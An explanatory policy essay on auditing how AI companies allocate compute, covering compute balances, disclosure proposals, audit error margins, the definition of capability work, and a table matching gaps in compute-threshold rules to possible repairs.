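Unlike capability, compute adds up across models. If auditors know how many chips a company has and how long they ran, the amounts attributed to training, research, customer service and idle time must add up to the total. Auditors can therefore draw up a compute balance, much like the gas balance for an oil field, and it can reveal work that has moved between categories.

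In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed three things that AI companies should report: how they allocate compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

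In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its compute bill for half a year was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third, or under about $3 billion, went to serving customers. A training-compute threshold covers only the part of the research bill that goes into a counted model. The split in dollars doesn't exactly match the split in compute, because companies pay different prices for different chips. The research figure also doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning or safety work.

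Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any agreement to slow AI development would need audited figures of this kind. An auditor would have to check that a company's known chips did what it reported and that it had no hidden chips. Otherwise the company could obey a limit on pretraining in one data centre and break it in another. Even a rule that only required safeguards would need the same checks, because someone could switch the safeguards off on unmonitored chips.

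*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company's disclosure and shows the same company after it has moved compute away from making models more capable. The figures are illustrative.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Running safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
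| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first row includes a small amount of compute that served customers and later supplied training data for the next model. This is a sensible place to count compute that has both uses.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the companion site, describes the records this would take. A company would log each job's chip-hours, along with details such as who ran it, on which model and with what data. According to the site, a basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but extra measures could limit the error to an estimated 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability work might be using 26%, nearly a third more. The records would then be accurate enough to detect a large shift, but not to enforce an exact limit.

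Someone must also decide what counts as capability work. Research on how models reason may make them both safer and more capable. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes classifying doubtful work as capability work, because wrongly exempting it would do more harm than wrongly counting it. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave no incentive to move compute into safety. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which keeps the task manageable. But a better training method that one researcher finds with a few chips would still raise capability and barely appear in the compute figures.

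Disclosure also doesn't restrict anything by itself, and it can't reveal a shift caused by a limit unless it began before the limit did.

### Matching repairs to gaps

| Kind of gap | Example | Repair that addresses it | What it would still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The law doesn't count a stage of training | A teacher model's compute in California | Add the stage to the count | Valuable work that uses little compute |
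| A FLOP produces more capability than when the law was written | Frontier Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP | Lower the number, and review it every year | Strong models below the new number |
| Some kinds of training add more capability per FLOP | A model with unusually effective reinforcement learning | Trigger on tested capability, because nobody knows the right weights | Models that nobody tests |
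| Longer runs make a finished model more capable | A horizon of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 at 50 million | Fix a high test budget, and test again if the developer raises customers' limits | Users of open models who exceed the test budget |
| A few people use very large amounts of running compute for harmful tasks | Repeated attacks on company networks | Monitor compute per task | Private hardware, and jobs split among accounts |
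| A developer moves work to stay below a limit | Heavier reinforcement learning under a pretraining cap | Regulate the company, and audit how it allocates compute | Hidden chips, and small developers |
| The danger comes from how people use a model | A weak model in a safety-critical system | Regulate the application | General agents with many uses |
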